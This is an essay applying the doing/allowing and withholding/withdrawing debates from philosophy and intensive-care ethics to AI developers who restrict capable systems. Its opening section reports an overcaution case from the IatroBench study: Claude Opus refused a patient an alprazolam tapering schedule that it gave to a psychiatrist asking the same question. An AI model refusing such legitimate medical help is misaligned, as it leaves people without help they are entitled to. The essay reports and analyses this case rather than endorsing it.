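# Withholding versus withdrawing aid when AI developers restrict a capable system

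## The question and its terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often restrict them. A restriction is any step by which a developer stops people from using something its system can do, such as switching off a feature, blocking a kind of question, retiring a model or keeping an ability out of a public release. The developer may fear misuse or a dangerous mistake by the system, but people whom the ability would have helped go without it. Many people think that taking help away from someone is closer to harming them than never offering it, so it matters whether a restriction withdraws help or withholds it.

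In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an assistant that answers drug-dosing questions for rural clinics without a pharmacist. A nurse enters a child's age, weight and kidney function, and the assistant returns a dose. After two years the developer decides that the risk of a fatal wrong answer is too great and switches off the dosing answers. A second developer has an assistant that could do the job equally well, but it makes the same decision before launch and never offers dosing answers. In both cases, a nurse then misreads a printed table and gives a child too much gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing, and the child goes partly deaf. Either assistant would have caught the mistake.

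Neither developer made the nurse misread the table, and both could have prevented the injury. But only the clinics that lost their assistant can complain that a developer took away help they already had.

Withholding aid means not starting to give a form of help, while withdrawing aid means stopping or removing help that someone already receives. A developer that has never offered answers to dosing questions is withholding them. A single restriction can be a withdrawal for some people and a withholding for others. If a developer switches off dosing answers that clinics are using, it withdraws them from those clinics and withholds them from any clinic that would have signed up later.

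Some AI models already withhold help of this kind. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested several models on matched clinical questions, each asked once in a patient's words and once as a consultation from a doctor. One patient had ten days' supply left of alprazolam, an anxiety drug that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly. The patient's psychiatrist had retired and their family doctor would not prescribe it. In all five graded replies to the patient, Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to give a tapering schedule, although it warned against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. It gave a schedule in all five replies to the psychiatrist's version. The two versions also differ in wording and clinical detail, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the doctor's credentials. The refusal counts as withholding because the patient never had a schedule that could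 be taken away.

### Doing harm and allowing harm

Doing harm means causing it oneself, while allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that has another source. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard (2012) illustrates the difference with a story about a mountain rescue worker.

You are driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital when you see a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free Charlie, Alistair and Bryan will die because of the delay. If you drive on, the boulder will crush Charlie. Woollard assumes that you may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is sitting in the road, and you can only get through in time by pushing it down the slope towards Charlie. If you refuse to push it, Alistair and Bryan will die, and Charlie will eventually be rescued. As in the first case, you can save two people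 while one dies, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

The usual explanation is the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On this view, saving two lives justifies leaving Charlie to the boulder but not crushing him with it. The doctrine does not imply that allowing harm is always acceptable or that doing harm is always wrong. A parent who lets a child starve has allowed harm and behaved appallingly, and most people accept some killing in self-defence.

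Woollard defends the doctrine first by considering what would follow if doing and allowing were on a par. Either we could kill people to protect our own projects, much as we now decline to give up those projects to save strangers, or we would have to make constant sacrifices to save lives. Her deeper argument, summarised in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), concerns what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop is not really mine if other people may use it whenever they like, or if I must type up strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden me. The same goes for my body. So people need protection against having harm done to them, and they also need some freedom to let harm happen when preventing it would use up what is theirs.

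The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the best-known attack on the doctrine, by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones is no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She thinks that if killing one of them could bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

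Warren Quinn's reply is more useful for thinking about developers. Quinn grants that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing, and says the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify each. The police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but when they break in without a good reason, their conduct is, if anything, worse. In the case of the clinics, the doctrine therefore bears on how strong the developer's safety reasons have to be, not on how much to blame a developer that had no good reason.

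Switching off the dosing assistant seems unlike pushing a boulder, because the harm came from a misread table and the assistant was preventing it. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, calls this enabling harm. She thinks of a harm as the end of a sequence of events. People do harm when they start the sequence, or keep it going after it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm when they could stop the sequence and don't. They enable harm when they remove an obstacle, or barrier, that was holding the sequence back, such as a net, a ventilator or a warning system. Foot counts enabling as a way of allowing harm. Other philosophers count it as doing harm, decide case by case, or put it in a category of its own, and they debate examples such as a firefighter who moves a safety net.

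### Action and inaction

In the clinic case, one developer changed a setting to turn the dosing answers off, and the other did nothing. That difference does not settle the case, at least on Foot's view and Woollard's, because whether a person acted is separate from whether that person did harm.

Suppose you cancel a standing monthly payment to a charity that feeds starving children. In an early version of the case, by Jonathan Bennett, a would-be benefactor telephones a lawyer to stop the payment, and a child dies. Cancelling is plainly an action, but Woollard said in an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall that it still only allows harm, because all you do is stop your own money from helping. A person can also do harm through inaction. Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up.

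Quinn disagrees. On his account, a person does harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm when that contribution is an inaction. Cancelling the payment therefore seems to be a case of doing harm. He suggested that some withdrawals of aid would need special treatment but never said what treatment. Woollard objects that Quinn also gives no principled account of what makes something an action.

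Help can also stop without anyone acting. Quinn describes a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes out and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death by not doing something he usually does. The dosing assistant could stop in the same way. If the developer let its licence for the drug database lapse, the answers would stop and the clinics would lose the same help as if an engineer had turned the feature off. It would be strange if the developer's responsibility to the clinics depended on which of these happened.

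Woollard thinks the difference between action and inaction still matters morally, as does the difference between doing and allowing harm. In her view, people are drawn to call an active withdrawal "doing harm" because they correctly notice that it is an action. This leaves room for a middle position, in which the developer that switched off the answers only allowed harm but still needs a somewhat better reason than the developer that never offered them.

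### Two questions

The first question is whether a given restriction is a withdrawal. If it is, the second is whether it is worse than withholding the same help would have been.

Whether a restriction is a withdrawal depends mostly on facts about the people affected and on what counts as already receiving help. A clinic that consulted the assistant every day was receiving help. The answer is less clear for a clinic that had paid for the service but never used it, or for one that kept it for emergencies and had not yet had one.

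Whether an act is a withdrawal is a separate question from whether withdrawing is morally worse than withholding. Many medical ethicists recognize that stopping a treatment is a withdrawal but don't think that makes it worse. They accept the equivalence thesis, according to which it is permissible to withdraw a treatment if it is permissible to withhold it, other things being equal. *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* notes that health professionals and families nevertheless find withdrawal much harder to agree to.

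The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because "withdrawal" already sounds like an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experimental work by Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which people's moral appraisal of a behaviour affected whether they saw it as doing or allowing. A critic who already dislikes a restriction may therefore be quicker to describe it as doing harm, and a defender may be quicker to describe it as a decision not to offer something.

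### Worse off than when?

The answer to the moral question may depend on the baseline, the situation we compare an outcome with to decide whether someone has been made worse off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the clinics made six serious dosing errors per thousand prescriptions before they had the assistant, two while they had it, and six again after it was switched off. The clinics are worse off than they were the day before the switch-off, but their error rate is the same as before the assistant existed, and they had two years with fewer errors in between.

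Suppose the clinics gave up a telephone line to a hospital pharmacist while they had the assistant, and errors now rise to nine. The clinics are then worse off on either comparison. They might also have turned down a rival service that would have kept the rate at three. In that case, even a return to six leaves them worse off than if the developer had never offered the assistant. A developer that never offered dosing answers could not have left them worse off in either of these ways.

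Much of American negligence law uses something like the earlier baseline. Gringras, in *Defensive AI* (2026), explains the rule on voluntary undertakings: a person who had no duty to help, but does so carelessly, is liable if the carelessness increases the risk or if the other person comes to harm by relying on the help. He sums it up as a duty not to leave people worse off than you found them. His most telling precedent is *Florence v. Goldberg*, a New York case of 1978. The police had posted guards at school crossings for so long that parents relied on them and let their children walk alone. One day a guard was absent and a car struck a child, and the court held the city liable. If the city had never posted guards, those parents might have walked their children to school. Gringras applies the rule to chatbots that give falsely reassuring medical answers, not to developers that remove a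 feature, but the crossing guard case closely resembles that of the clinics that gave up their telephone line.

Psychologists have found that people's judgements shift with the baseline even when the outcomes stay the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same plan as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. The first wording makes the result sound like a gain and the second like a loss, and people give losses more weight. Some critics suspect that the intuition behind the doctrine of doing and allowing is only this framing effect. If they are right, the feeling that the clinics have suffered a special wrong may only reflect our habit of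 measuring from the day before the switch-off.

Kamm offers two replies. In the first, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes arrives, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Everyone in the story stands to lose a life they now have, so the difference between losses and missed gains can't explain why it still seems wrong to run the person over. She also argues that there is a correct baseline, which is whatever would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except in cases where several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. Camilla Colombo objects that this already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing.

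Colombo's objection is stronger for software than for boulders. A boulder rolls on unless somebody interferes, so what not intervening means is fairly clear. But the developer of the dosing assistant pays for servers and maintenance every day. If switching the assistant off is the intervention, the baseline is a working assistant, and the clinics have lost something. If running the assistant is the intervention, the baseline is a clinic with a printed table, and the developer has merely stopped adding to it.

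### What others have written

No published paper appears to ask directly whether a developer that restricts an AI system is withdrawing aid or only withholding it. Philosophical work that applies the distinction between doing and allowing to machines is mostly about harm the machines might do. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers driverless cars that must run over one person or another. She concludes that how the distinction applies to the people who design and use such cars depends partly on conventions that society has yet to settle.

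Other work deals with people who lose an AI service. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites research by Luo and Chen that treats discontinuing a model as a form of "dispossession" that existing legal and ethical frameworks do not adequately address. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that companies face few expectations to provide continuity plans or help with the transition when they close a companion service. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that people will come to depend on assistants for essential daily tasks, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) suggests that developers may owe their users a duty of care because they cultivated that reliance. These are reasons to think that developers owe something to existing users, but they do not settle whether cutting those users off is worse than never having helped them, or how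 good a reason a developer needs for cutting them off.

The answer therefore has to draw on medical ethics and moral philosophy. Medicine is the natural place to begin, because the choice between stopping help and never starting it is starkest when a patient needs life support.

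## Life support: stopping treatment and not starting it

Intensive care doctors sometimes decide against putting a patient on a ventilator, then find that the patient is already on one. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*, describe a fictional case based on real ones. Mr W, a fifty-year-old with pneumonia, arrives at an emergency department too breathless and drowsy to say what he wants. The intensive care consultant asks a junior doctor to stay with him, then telephones his wife. She says that Mr W has a rapidly worsening neurological disease and that she does not believe he would want intensive care for a chest infection. The consultant decides not to admit him to intensive care, but the junior doctor has misunderstood the instructions and already put him on a ventilator.

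The consultant would readily have kept Mr W off the ventilator, but he is reluctant to take him off it. He rules out any increase in support and reduces it as Mr W improves. Two days later Mr W moves to an ordinary ward. If the phone call had been a few minutes shorter, he would not have had the treatment.

Wilkinson, a specialist in newborn intensive care, and Savulescu, a philosopher, see no good reason for the consultant's change of mind. They defend a version of the equivalence thesis in which, other things being equal, doctors may withdraw a treatment if and only if they may withhold it.

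This is a claim about what is permissible, and it leaves open what is right for a particular patient. Somebody who thinks Mr W needed a ventilator from the start can accept the thesis, and will conclude that withholding it and withdrawing it would both be wrong. "Other things being equal" means that the patient's illness, prospects and wishes and other patients' needs are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that treatment has begun in one of them.

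Opponents usually think that doctors need a stronger reason to withdraw treatment than to withhold it. Suppose, on an invented scale, that withholding requires reasons of strength 5 and withdrawing requires 7. If the reasons against treating have a strength of 6, doctors may leave a patient off the ventilator but may not take a patient off it. If withdrawing required only 5.1, cases where doctors may withhold but not withdraw would be rare. So two people who both reject the thesis may disagree about very few patients or about a great many.

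### The courts and the guidelines

English law adopted the thesis in the case of Tony Bland. In April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football ground cut off oxygen to the brain of Bland, a 17-year-old Liverpool supporter. He never regained consciousness. Three years later he could breathe on his own but not swallow, and hospital staff fed him through a tube in his nose. Doctors agreed that he would never recover, though he might live for many years. His parents and his consultant wanted to stop the feeding, and the hospital trust asked the courts to confirm that this would be lawful.

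In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), a lawyer acting for Bland argued that the doctors had a duty to feed him and would be guilty of manslaughter, if not murder, if they stopped. The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Goff accepted that a doctor may have to take some positive step to end life support, but he classed the doctor's conduct as an omission, "no different from not initiating life support in the first place". Either way, the doctor refrains from a step that might keep the patient from dying of an existing condition. Lord Goff contrasted the doctor with an intruder who maliciously switches off the same machine, which is not an omission because the intruder interferes with treatment that someone else is giving. Giving a lethal injection remained unlawful.

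Calling the withdrawal an omission did not by itself make it lawful, because an omission can breach a duty. Lord Keith said that people who take charge of someone helpless cannot lawfully give up that responsibility unless they arrange for someone else to take it over. He also said that a doctor may not, in general, stop treating an unconscious patient who is benefiting from the treatment. Bland's treatment could lawfully stop because a large body of medical opinion saw no benefit to him in continuing it. This limits how far a software developer could rely on the judgment. The dosing assistant was catching mistakes, so the clinics resemble a patient whom the treatment is helping. If the developer had a duty to keep helping them, it could not escape that duty by calling the switch-off an omission.

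Professional bodies mostly accept the thesis as well. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite a 2006 review of guidelines and decision aids on life support. Of the 29 documents that mentioned the matter, 28 treated withholding and withdrawing as ethically or legally equivalent. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* (2024) treats the two together and distinguishes both from euthanasia.

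### Paula and Theo

*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu, 2019) applies the thesis to two hypothetical infants. One of them, Paula, is born after 23 weeks of pregnancy. Her doctors estimate that she has about a 40 percent chance of surviving and, if she survives, a 15 to 20 percent chance of severe neurological impairment. Of a hundred infants with those prospects, about sixty would die, six to eight would live with severe impairment and thirty-two to thirty-four would live without it.

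The doctors would have let Paula's parents refuse resuscitation, but the labour is so rapid that the parents have no time to think, and they ask for everything possible. A week later, after talking to their family, they ask the doctors to stop intensive care. Paula's prospects are the same as they were at birth, but the doctors refuse, saying they would stop only if death or severe impairment were much more likely.

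Wilkinson and colleagues find nothing in Paula's situation to justify refusing to stop treatment that her doctors would have agreed not to start. In either case she would probably die, and the cause would be extreme prematurity. The doctors would also intend the same thing, to act in her interests and respect her parents' wishes, and would be equally responsible for the decision. The refusal also has odd implications. If Paula's ventilator came loose by accident, her doctors might feel free not to reconnect it, although they would never have disconnected it themselves. They would have listened if her parents had changed their minds just before the breathing tube went in, but not a couple of minutes later.

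Theo is six months old and has a genetic disorder. A new drug might prolong his life, but it is very expensive and in short supply, so the public health system reserves it for infants without other serious illnesses. Theo qualifies. A month after he starts the drug, he stops breathing for a time and suffers serious brain damage, so he no longer qualifies. If the damage had come two months earlier, he would never have received the drug. His parents want him to stay on it, and his doctors are reluctant to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues think the only question is whether the health system is justified in giving this drug to an infant in Theo's condition. If it is not, they can't see why his having already received some should change that.

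Paula's parents want her treatment to stop because they think it is bad for her. Theo's parents want his to continue, and the reason for stopping it is that other children need the drug more. Restrictions on AI systems can resemble either case. A developer that switches off dosing answers because a wrong one might kill a child considers the help too dangerous for the people who receive it. A developer that removes a feature because strangers are misusing it asks its honest users to go without for the sake of other people, much as the health system asks Theo's family to.

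### What clinicians think

In most surveys, many clinicians have disagreed with the guidelines, but in the latest one most agreed with them. Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, sent a questionnaire to 360 doctors at nine Swedish units that treat critically ill children and collected 55 complete answers in August and September 2024. Of those 55 doctors, 89 percent agreed that there is no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing. Only 78 percent rejected the statement that withholding is more acceptable, so at least six doctors who saw no ethical difference did not reject a statement that contradicts that view. Nearly three quarters thought it acceptable to withdraw life support even when the child and the guardians both want it to continue. Only about 15 percent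 of the doctors gave complete answers, and they may have been the ones with the most settled views.

*Physicians' experiences and perceptions* (2024), a study of doctors at Chiang Mai University Hospital in Thailand, concludes that physicians usually perceive withdrawing treatment differently from withholding it, because withdrawing feels more like taking action and can be harder emotionally.

Earlier surveys found much lower figures than the later Swedish ones. In 2010 Wilkinson and Savulescu surveyed 49 intensive care doctors in the Oxfordshire region of England and found that 39 percent thought withholding and withdrawing ethically equivalent. Only 35 percent thought them legally equivalent, seventeen years after the Bland judgment. They also cite a large study, published in 2000, of doctors who treat newborns in ten European countries, where the share who saw no difference ranged from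 21 to 54 percent. In the mid-1990s the share was 20 percent among British nurses and 30 to 40 percent among American doctors and nurses. In a 1992 survey of 148 Swedish intensive care staff, it was 37 percent.

Some of the rise from 37 to 89 percent over three decades may reflect a real change in Swedish opinion, but the recent survey covered only doctors. Nearly all of them had personal experience of end-of-life decisions for children, and few of those invited took part.

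The Oxfordshire doctors also considered two cases in which two patients need the same bed. In the first, both patients are waiting for it, North with a 50 percent chance of survival if admitted and South with a 90 percent chance. In the second, West already has the bed and a 50 percent chance, and East arrives with a 90 percent chance. Most of the doctors, 83 percent, would withhold the bed from North and admit South, but only 9 percent would withdraw it from West to make room for East.

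### Withdrawal aversion and the equivalence test

Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that such answers reflect a bias they call withdrawal aversion, a non-rational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it. They connect it with loss aversion and with status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave 125 American chest physicians one of two versions of a case in which a treatment was of doubtful benefit or might do harm. The physicians were twice as likely to continue the treatment if someone had already started it as to start it themselves.

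If doctors have this bias, some patients may stay on treatment that does them no good, perhaps in a bed that someone else needs. Others may never get a treatment that might have helped, because doctors who expect to find it very hard to stop decide not to begin. A software company could make the same mistake by never releasing a feature, even for a trial, because it expects an outcry if it later removes it.

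Wilkinson and Savulescu estimate how many lives are lost because doctors are reluctant to withdraw treatment. England and Wales had about 80,800 intensive care admissions a year, and in 9.9 percent of them, or roughly 8,000, doctors eventually withdrew all active treatment. If doctors made that decision one day earlier for a quarter of these patients, they would free about 2,000 bed-days a year, enough to treat 400 more patients for five days each. Intensive care cuts the risk of death for these additional patients by about 25 percentage points, so about 100 more would survive. The calculation assumes that every freed bed goes to a patient whom the unit would otherwise have refused. It also assumes that doctors' reluctance delayed a quarter of the withdrawals by a day, which nobody has measured.

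To counter the bias, Wilkinson and colleagues propose an equivalence test. If doctors would be prepared to withhold a treatment from a new patient with the same illness, prognosis and preferences as a current patient, they should be prepared to withdraw it from the current patient. A new infant with Theo's disorder and brain damage would not get the drug, so Theo should come off it.

They suggest some companion tests. In the "if I'd only known" test, doctors ask whether they would have started treatment had they known at the outset what they know now. Another test is for doctors who would neither reduce nor increase a patient's support. They imagine that the patient was already on a higher level and ask whether they would reduce it to the present one. If not, they may be attached to whatever level the patient is on. Doctors can also ask whether colleagues would withdraw treatment from a similar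 patient.

The developer of the dosing assistant could run the equivalence test by asking whether it would accept a new clinic that applied the day after it decided the answers were too risky. It would not, so consistency seems to require cutting off the existing clinics as well. But the test works only if the new clinic is identical to the existing ones. Some existing clinics gave up their telephone line to a pharmacist, which a clinic that had never had the assistant would not have done.

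Some evidence also suggests that the public does not share a general preference for withholding. In *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding*, Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2025) asked 1,404 British adults how far they agreed with eleven statements about rationing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half read versions about withdrawing treatment and half read versions about withholding it. Average support for rationing was nearly the same, at 3.61 for withdrawing and 3.57 for withholding. Participants judged withholding worse on four statements and withdrawing worse on two. A simple bias against withdrawing should have produced a more consistent pattern.

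However, in a detailed case about a treatment that was not worth its cost, the same participants found withdrawing it less acceptable than withholding it. They also objected more when a policy took the treatment away than when a doctor did so at the bedside. If that holds for software, developers can expect stronger objections, since a restriction is nearly always a company policy applied to everyone at once.

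### Claims, plans and responsibilities

Some ethicists agree with the clinicians. In 1994 Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman argued that already being on a treatment gives a patient a claim to it. Patients can give up the claim, for instance if the treatment no longer helps them, and withdrawing is then no worse than withholding. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that appealing to a prior claim merely repeats that withdrawing is different, without explaining why.

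Lars Ursin (2019), in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, argues that withholding and withdrawing are not in general equivalent and that medical guidelines should be rewritten. One of his arguments is that actively causing something differs morally from letting it happen. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that most legal systems class both as omissions. Many countries allow doctors to withdraw treatment but forbid lethal injections, and if withdrawing were an action, those countries would have to be wrong either to allow the first or to forbid the second.

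Ursin also argues that people build their lives around a treatment once they have it, so taking it away restricts them more than never providing it would have. Wilkinson and colleagues call this a weak argument, because an unconscious adult on a ventilator has made no plans since the treatment began, and neither has an infant such as Paula or Theo. They add that if a patient has made such plans, other things are not equal, so the case is not a counterexample to the thesis.

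This last reply protects the thesis, but it concedes a good deal about the users of an AI system. They are awake, and many rearrange their work around the system, as the clinics did when they gave up the telephone line. Defenders of equivalence can agree that cutting those clinics off is worse than never having served them, but they will attribute the difference to the lost telephone line and not to the act of stopping. If a clinic kept its telephone line and its old routines, they will still hold that cutting it off is no worse than never having served it.

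The other argument that matters for developers is about responsibility. Ursin thinks doctors who begin a treatment take on a responsibility to the patient that they cannot simply give up. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Theo's doctors were looking after him before he started the drug and would continue to do so after it stopped. A specialist panel could also decide to stop the drug, and it might have told the family at the outset that Theo would receive it only while he qualified.

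Hospital doctors owe something to patients they have not yet begun to treat. Wilkinson and Savulescu imagine an emergency docter who is taking a history from a patient in no immediate danger when an ambulance brings in someone whose heart has stopped. The doctor's existing relationship with the first patient would not justify refusing to leave.

This reply is much weaker for a software company. An emergency department must attend to anyone who comes in, but a developer does not normally have to accept any particular clinic as a customer. It may owe nothing to a clinic that has never signed up, yet have obligations to one that has used its dosing answers for two years. Ursin's argument from responsibility may therefore be stronger for AI developers than for the doctors he had in mind.

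Hofmann (2019), in *Categorical Mistakes and Moral Biases in the Withholding-Versus-Withdrawal Debate*, thinks the examples of Paula and Theo tend to support Ursin's case instead of refuting it, and accuses defenders of equivalence of having their own biases. He wants more research into how clinicians understand the difference. Ursin (2019) returned to the subject later that year in *Withholding Versus Withdrawing Treatment*, arguing that guidelines should leave out "theoretical equivalence".

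### The last ventilator

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and some guidelines denied any moral difference between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one. McGee and Carter (2021), in *The Equivalence Thesis and the Last Ventilator*, argue that this is a mistake. Defenders of equivalence usually compare a case in which a doctor withholds a treatment with a separate case in which a doctor withdraws it. McGee and Carter think we should also consider single cases in which a doctor must either withdraw a ventilator from one patient or withhold it from another.

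*Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, McGee and Carter's summary of their article, gives an example. Two patients with the same chance of survival reach intensive care at the same moment, and there is one ventilator left. The doctors toss a coin and connect the winner, patient A. Before the toss, it would have been fair for patient B to get the ventilator instead. Now it would be wrong to disconnect A and connect B, since nothing has happened to justify reopening a fair decision. A doctor can withdraw only what someone has already provided, so withdrawing a treatment that is helping always means reopening an earlier allocation, while withholding treatment usually does not.

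McGee and Carter accept that doctors may sometimes be justified in moving the ventilator to a newcomer with a better chance of survival, because that could save more lives. Wilkinson and Savulescu go further and criticise the rule of first come, first served itself. It favours wealthy and well-connected people, who tend to reach hospital sooner, and it would keep a patient with a 1 percent chance of survival in a bed that could save someone with a 99 percent chance. They also ask which rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would be West or East. With an even chance of being either, a person has a 25 percent chance of surviving if West keeps the bed and a 45 percent chance if East gets it. But this argument does not cover patients whose chances are equal, which is the case McGee and Carter rely on.

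A defender of equivalence could reply that the earlier allocation is one of the "other things" that must be equal. Suppose A has won the toss but nobody has connected the ventilator yet. Giving it to B then also seems unfair, although it would only be withholding it from A. McGee and Carter grant that an allocation can come before a decision to withhold, but they think one must come before every decision to withdraw. The disagreement is partly about whether an earlier allocation, if every withdrawal requires one, is part of what withdrawing is.

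A ventilator taken from one patient can go to another with an equal claim to it, but when a developer switches off the dosing answers, no other clinic receives them instead. McGee and Carter's argument would apply more directly if a company were short of computing capacity and moved it from existing customers to new ones.

### Withdrawal as a process

Emmerich and Gordijn, in *Beyond the Equivalence Thesis*, think that both sides have misunderstood what kind of thing a withdrawal is. They trace the equivalence thesis back to James Rachels's work on killing and letting die, which treated each as a single act that could be compared with the other. They see withdrawing treatment as a process, and think that disconnecting the ventilator is no more the whole of it than the final sprint is the whole of the Tour de France.

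One argument draws on practice theory, a family of ideas in sociology which holds that we can understand an action only as part of the wider activity it belongs to. Withdrawing life support usually comes after days or weeks of talks among doctors, nurses and relatives, and sometimes lawyers. Doctors often withhold it in an emergency, within minutes, when the patient is unconscious and no relative is there. By the time they consider withdrawing it, they also know more about how the patient responds to treatment. Other things are therefore almost never equal between the two decisions, and a general claim that assumes they are is of little use at the bedside.

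A defender of the thesis can say that it does not need a perfectly matched pair of real cases, just as Rachels did not need a real Smith and Jones. That seems logically right, since the thesis can be true even if no doctor ever meets a case to which it strictly applies. Doctors could then use it to see where to look for a justification, but it would not supply one. Emmerich and Gordijn do not show that withdrawing is worse, and the extra knowledge doctors have by that stage could make it the better choice.

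They also hold that "withholding" and "withdrawing" treatment are terms of medical practice and mean something different outside it. If so, a conclusion about ventilators does not simply carry over to software. To compare removing a feature with never launching it, we would have to look at what companies tell customers beforehand in each case, how long they consult, what they learn from use, and who helps the customers afterwards. The developer of the dosing assistant has two years of records about the assistant's mistakes, while the developer that never launched has only test results. The first developer's decision could be better informed, or it could be a hasty response to one frightening answer.

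### Where other things are not equal

Wilkinson and colleagues accept four kinds of case in which doctors may treat withdrawing differently from withholding. They regard all four as consistent with the thesis, because in each case something has changed besides the fact that treatment was started.

*Changed prognosis.* A patient's outlook may change after treatment begins. If Paula's chance of survival had risen well above 40 percent after a week, her doctors would have had a good reason to continue. New information can also favour stopping, as it did for Theo. Developers often get new information too, since they learn from use how frequently a system makes mistakes. If the dosing assistant proved safer than its developer had expected, that would count against switching it off, even though the developer might reasonably have withheld it before having that evidence.

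*Patient preference.* Some patients or families would agree not to start a treatment but would not agree to stop it, and where their wishes decide the matter, doctors should respect the difference. But parents can't insist on a treatment that poses a significant risk of serious harm to their child, and starting the treatment doesn't reduce that risk. Preferences also don't settle how to share out a scarce drug. Users of an AI system will often have strong feelings about losing it. A developer has good reason to defer to those feelings when the risk falls on the users, but much less when it falls on others, such as a child who could get a wrong dose because the nurse wanted to keep the assistant.

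If a health service took back an artificial leg or a pair of spectacles, the patient would have more reason to complain than if it had never supplied them, because the patient now owns them. Wilkinson and colleagues restrict this exception mostly to things made or altered for one person, who has come to expect to keep them. A prescription does not entitle a patient to all future supplies of the drug, and a patient in intensive care does not own the ventilator. Emmerich and McConville (2021) examine a less clear case, in which a hospital reallocates a personal ventilator that a chronically ill patient ordinarily depends on.

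Most AI services resemble the prescription, because the developer has to keep supplying them and the customer pays for access. But a clinic may have bought a device with the dosing software installed, or downloaded a model to its own computers. If the developer disabled that copy remotely, that would be closer to taking back the spectacles. Records and settings that a clinic has added to a service might also belong to the clinic, even if the service does not.

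*Bodily integrity.* To remove an implanted pacemaker against a patient's will, a doctor would have to restrain or sedate the patient and operate, which is far worse than declining to implant one. Wilkinson and colleagues don't think the same is true of disconnecting an unconscious patient from a ventilator. This difference will hardly ever apply to people who use an AI system on a screen. It could matter for someone with an implant that depends on a company's software. Even then, the company could disable the software without touching the patient, and the patient's complaint would be more about ownership or the harm that followed.

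For most users of AI systems, the most important difference between withdrawing help and withholding it is probably that people have arranged their lives around help they already receive, as Wilkinson and colleagues conceded in replying to Ursin. A provider can reduce this difference by saying at the start how the help might end. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that doctors offer some treatments on stated conditions, with agreed reasons for stopping, or for a fixed period after which treatment ends unless someone decides to renew it. In the survey by Strand and colleagues, participants broadly accepted rationing a treatment that works but costs too much only when doctor and patient had agreed on it beforehand.

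If the developer had offered its dosing answers for a one-year trial, with renewal only if serious errors stayed below a published rate, the clinics would have had a reason to keep their telephone lines. But such an agreement only helps people who can act on it. A clinic that already had no pharmacist or telephone line could have done little to prepare, even knowing exactly when it might lose the assistant.

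## Ventilators on timers

Israeli lawmakers took the idea of fixed-period treatment further with a law under which letting the period run out does not count as stopping treatment.

Israel's parliament passed *The Dying Patient Law, 2005* in December 2005. It covers patients with an incurable illness whom a doctor expects to die within six months even with treatment. Such a patient, if competent, may refuse to go on a ventilator. Once the ventilator is running, however, doctors may not withdraw it if that is liable to cause death, even at the patient's request. Israel therefore rejects the equivalence thesis for ventilators, while courts in most Western countries accept it.

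The ban applies to treatment that is continuous by nature. Doctors may decline to renew cyclical treatment, such as dialysis, where one session clearly ends before the next begins. They may also decline to restart a continuous treatment that stopped by accident. If a dying patient who does not want to be kept alive accidentally comes loose from a ventilator, an Israeli doctor may leave the patient disconnected, but may not disconnect the patient deliberately.

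The law also counts a naturally continuous treatment as cyclical if someone has planned in advance to give it in cycles "using appropriate technological means". The drafters had in mind a ventilator with a timer. The machine would stop when the set period ended, and a doctor who left it off would only be declining to start another cycle.

### How the timer was meant to work

According to Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, the manager of a religious Jewish hospital suggested to the hospital's rabbi in 1978 that ventilators be put on timers. Observant Jews already used timers to run electrical devices on the Sabbath, when they may not switch them on or off. The rabbi approved, but nothing came of the idea until the committee that drafted the law revived it.

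Ravitsky, who sat on that committee, explains the religious reasoning in *Timers on ventilators* (2005). Jewish law traditionally compares a dying person to a flickering candle that nobody may touch. Disconnecting a ventilator counts as touching the candle, but not connecting one doesn't. Because the procedure itself is wrong, disconnecting can be forbidden even when death is the right outcome.

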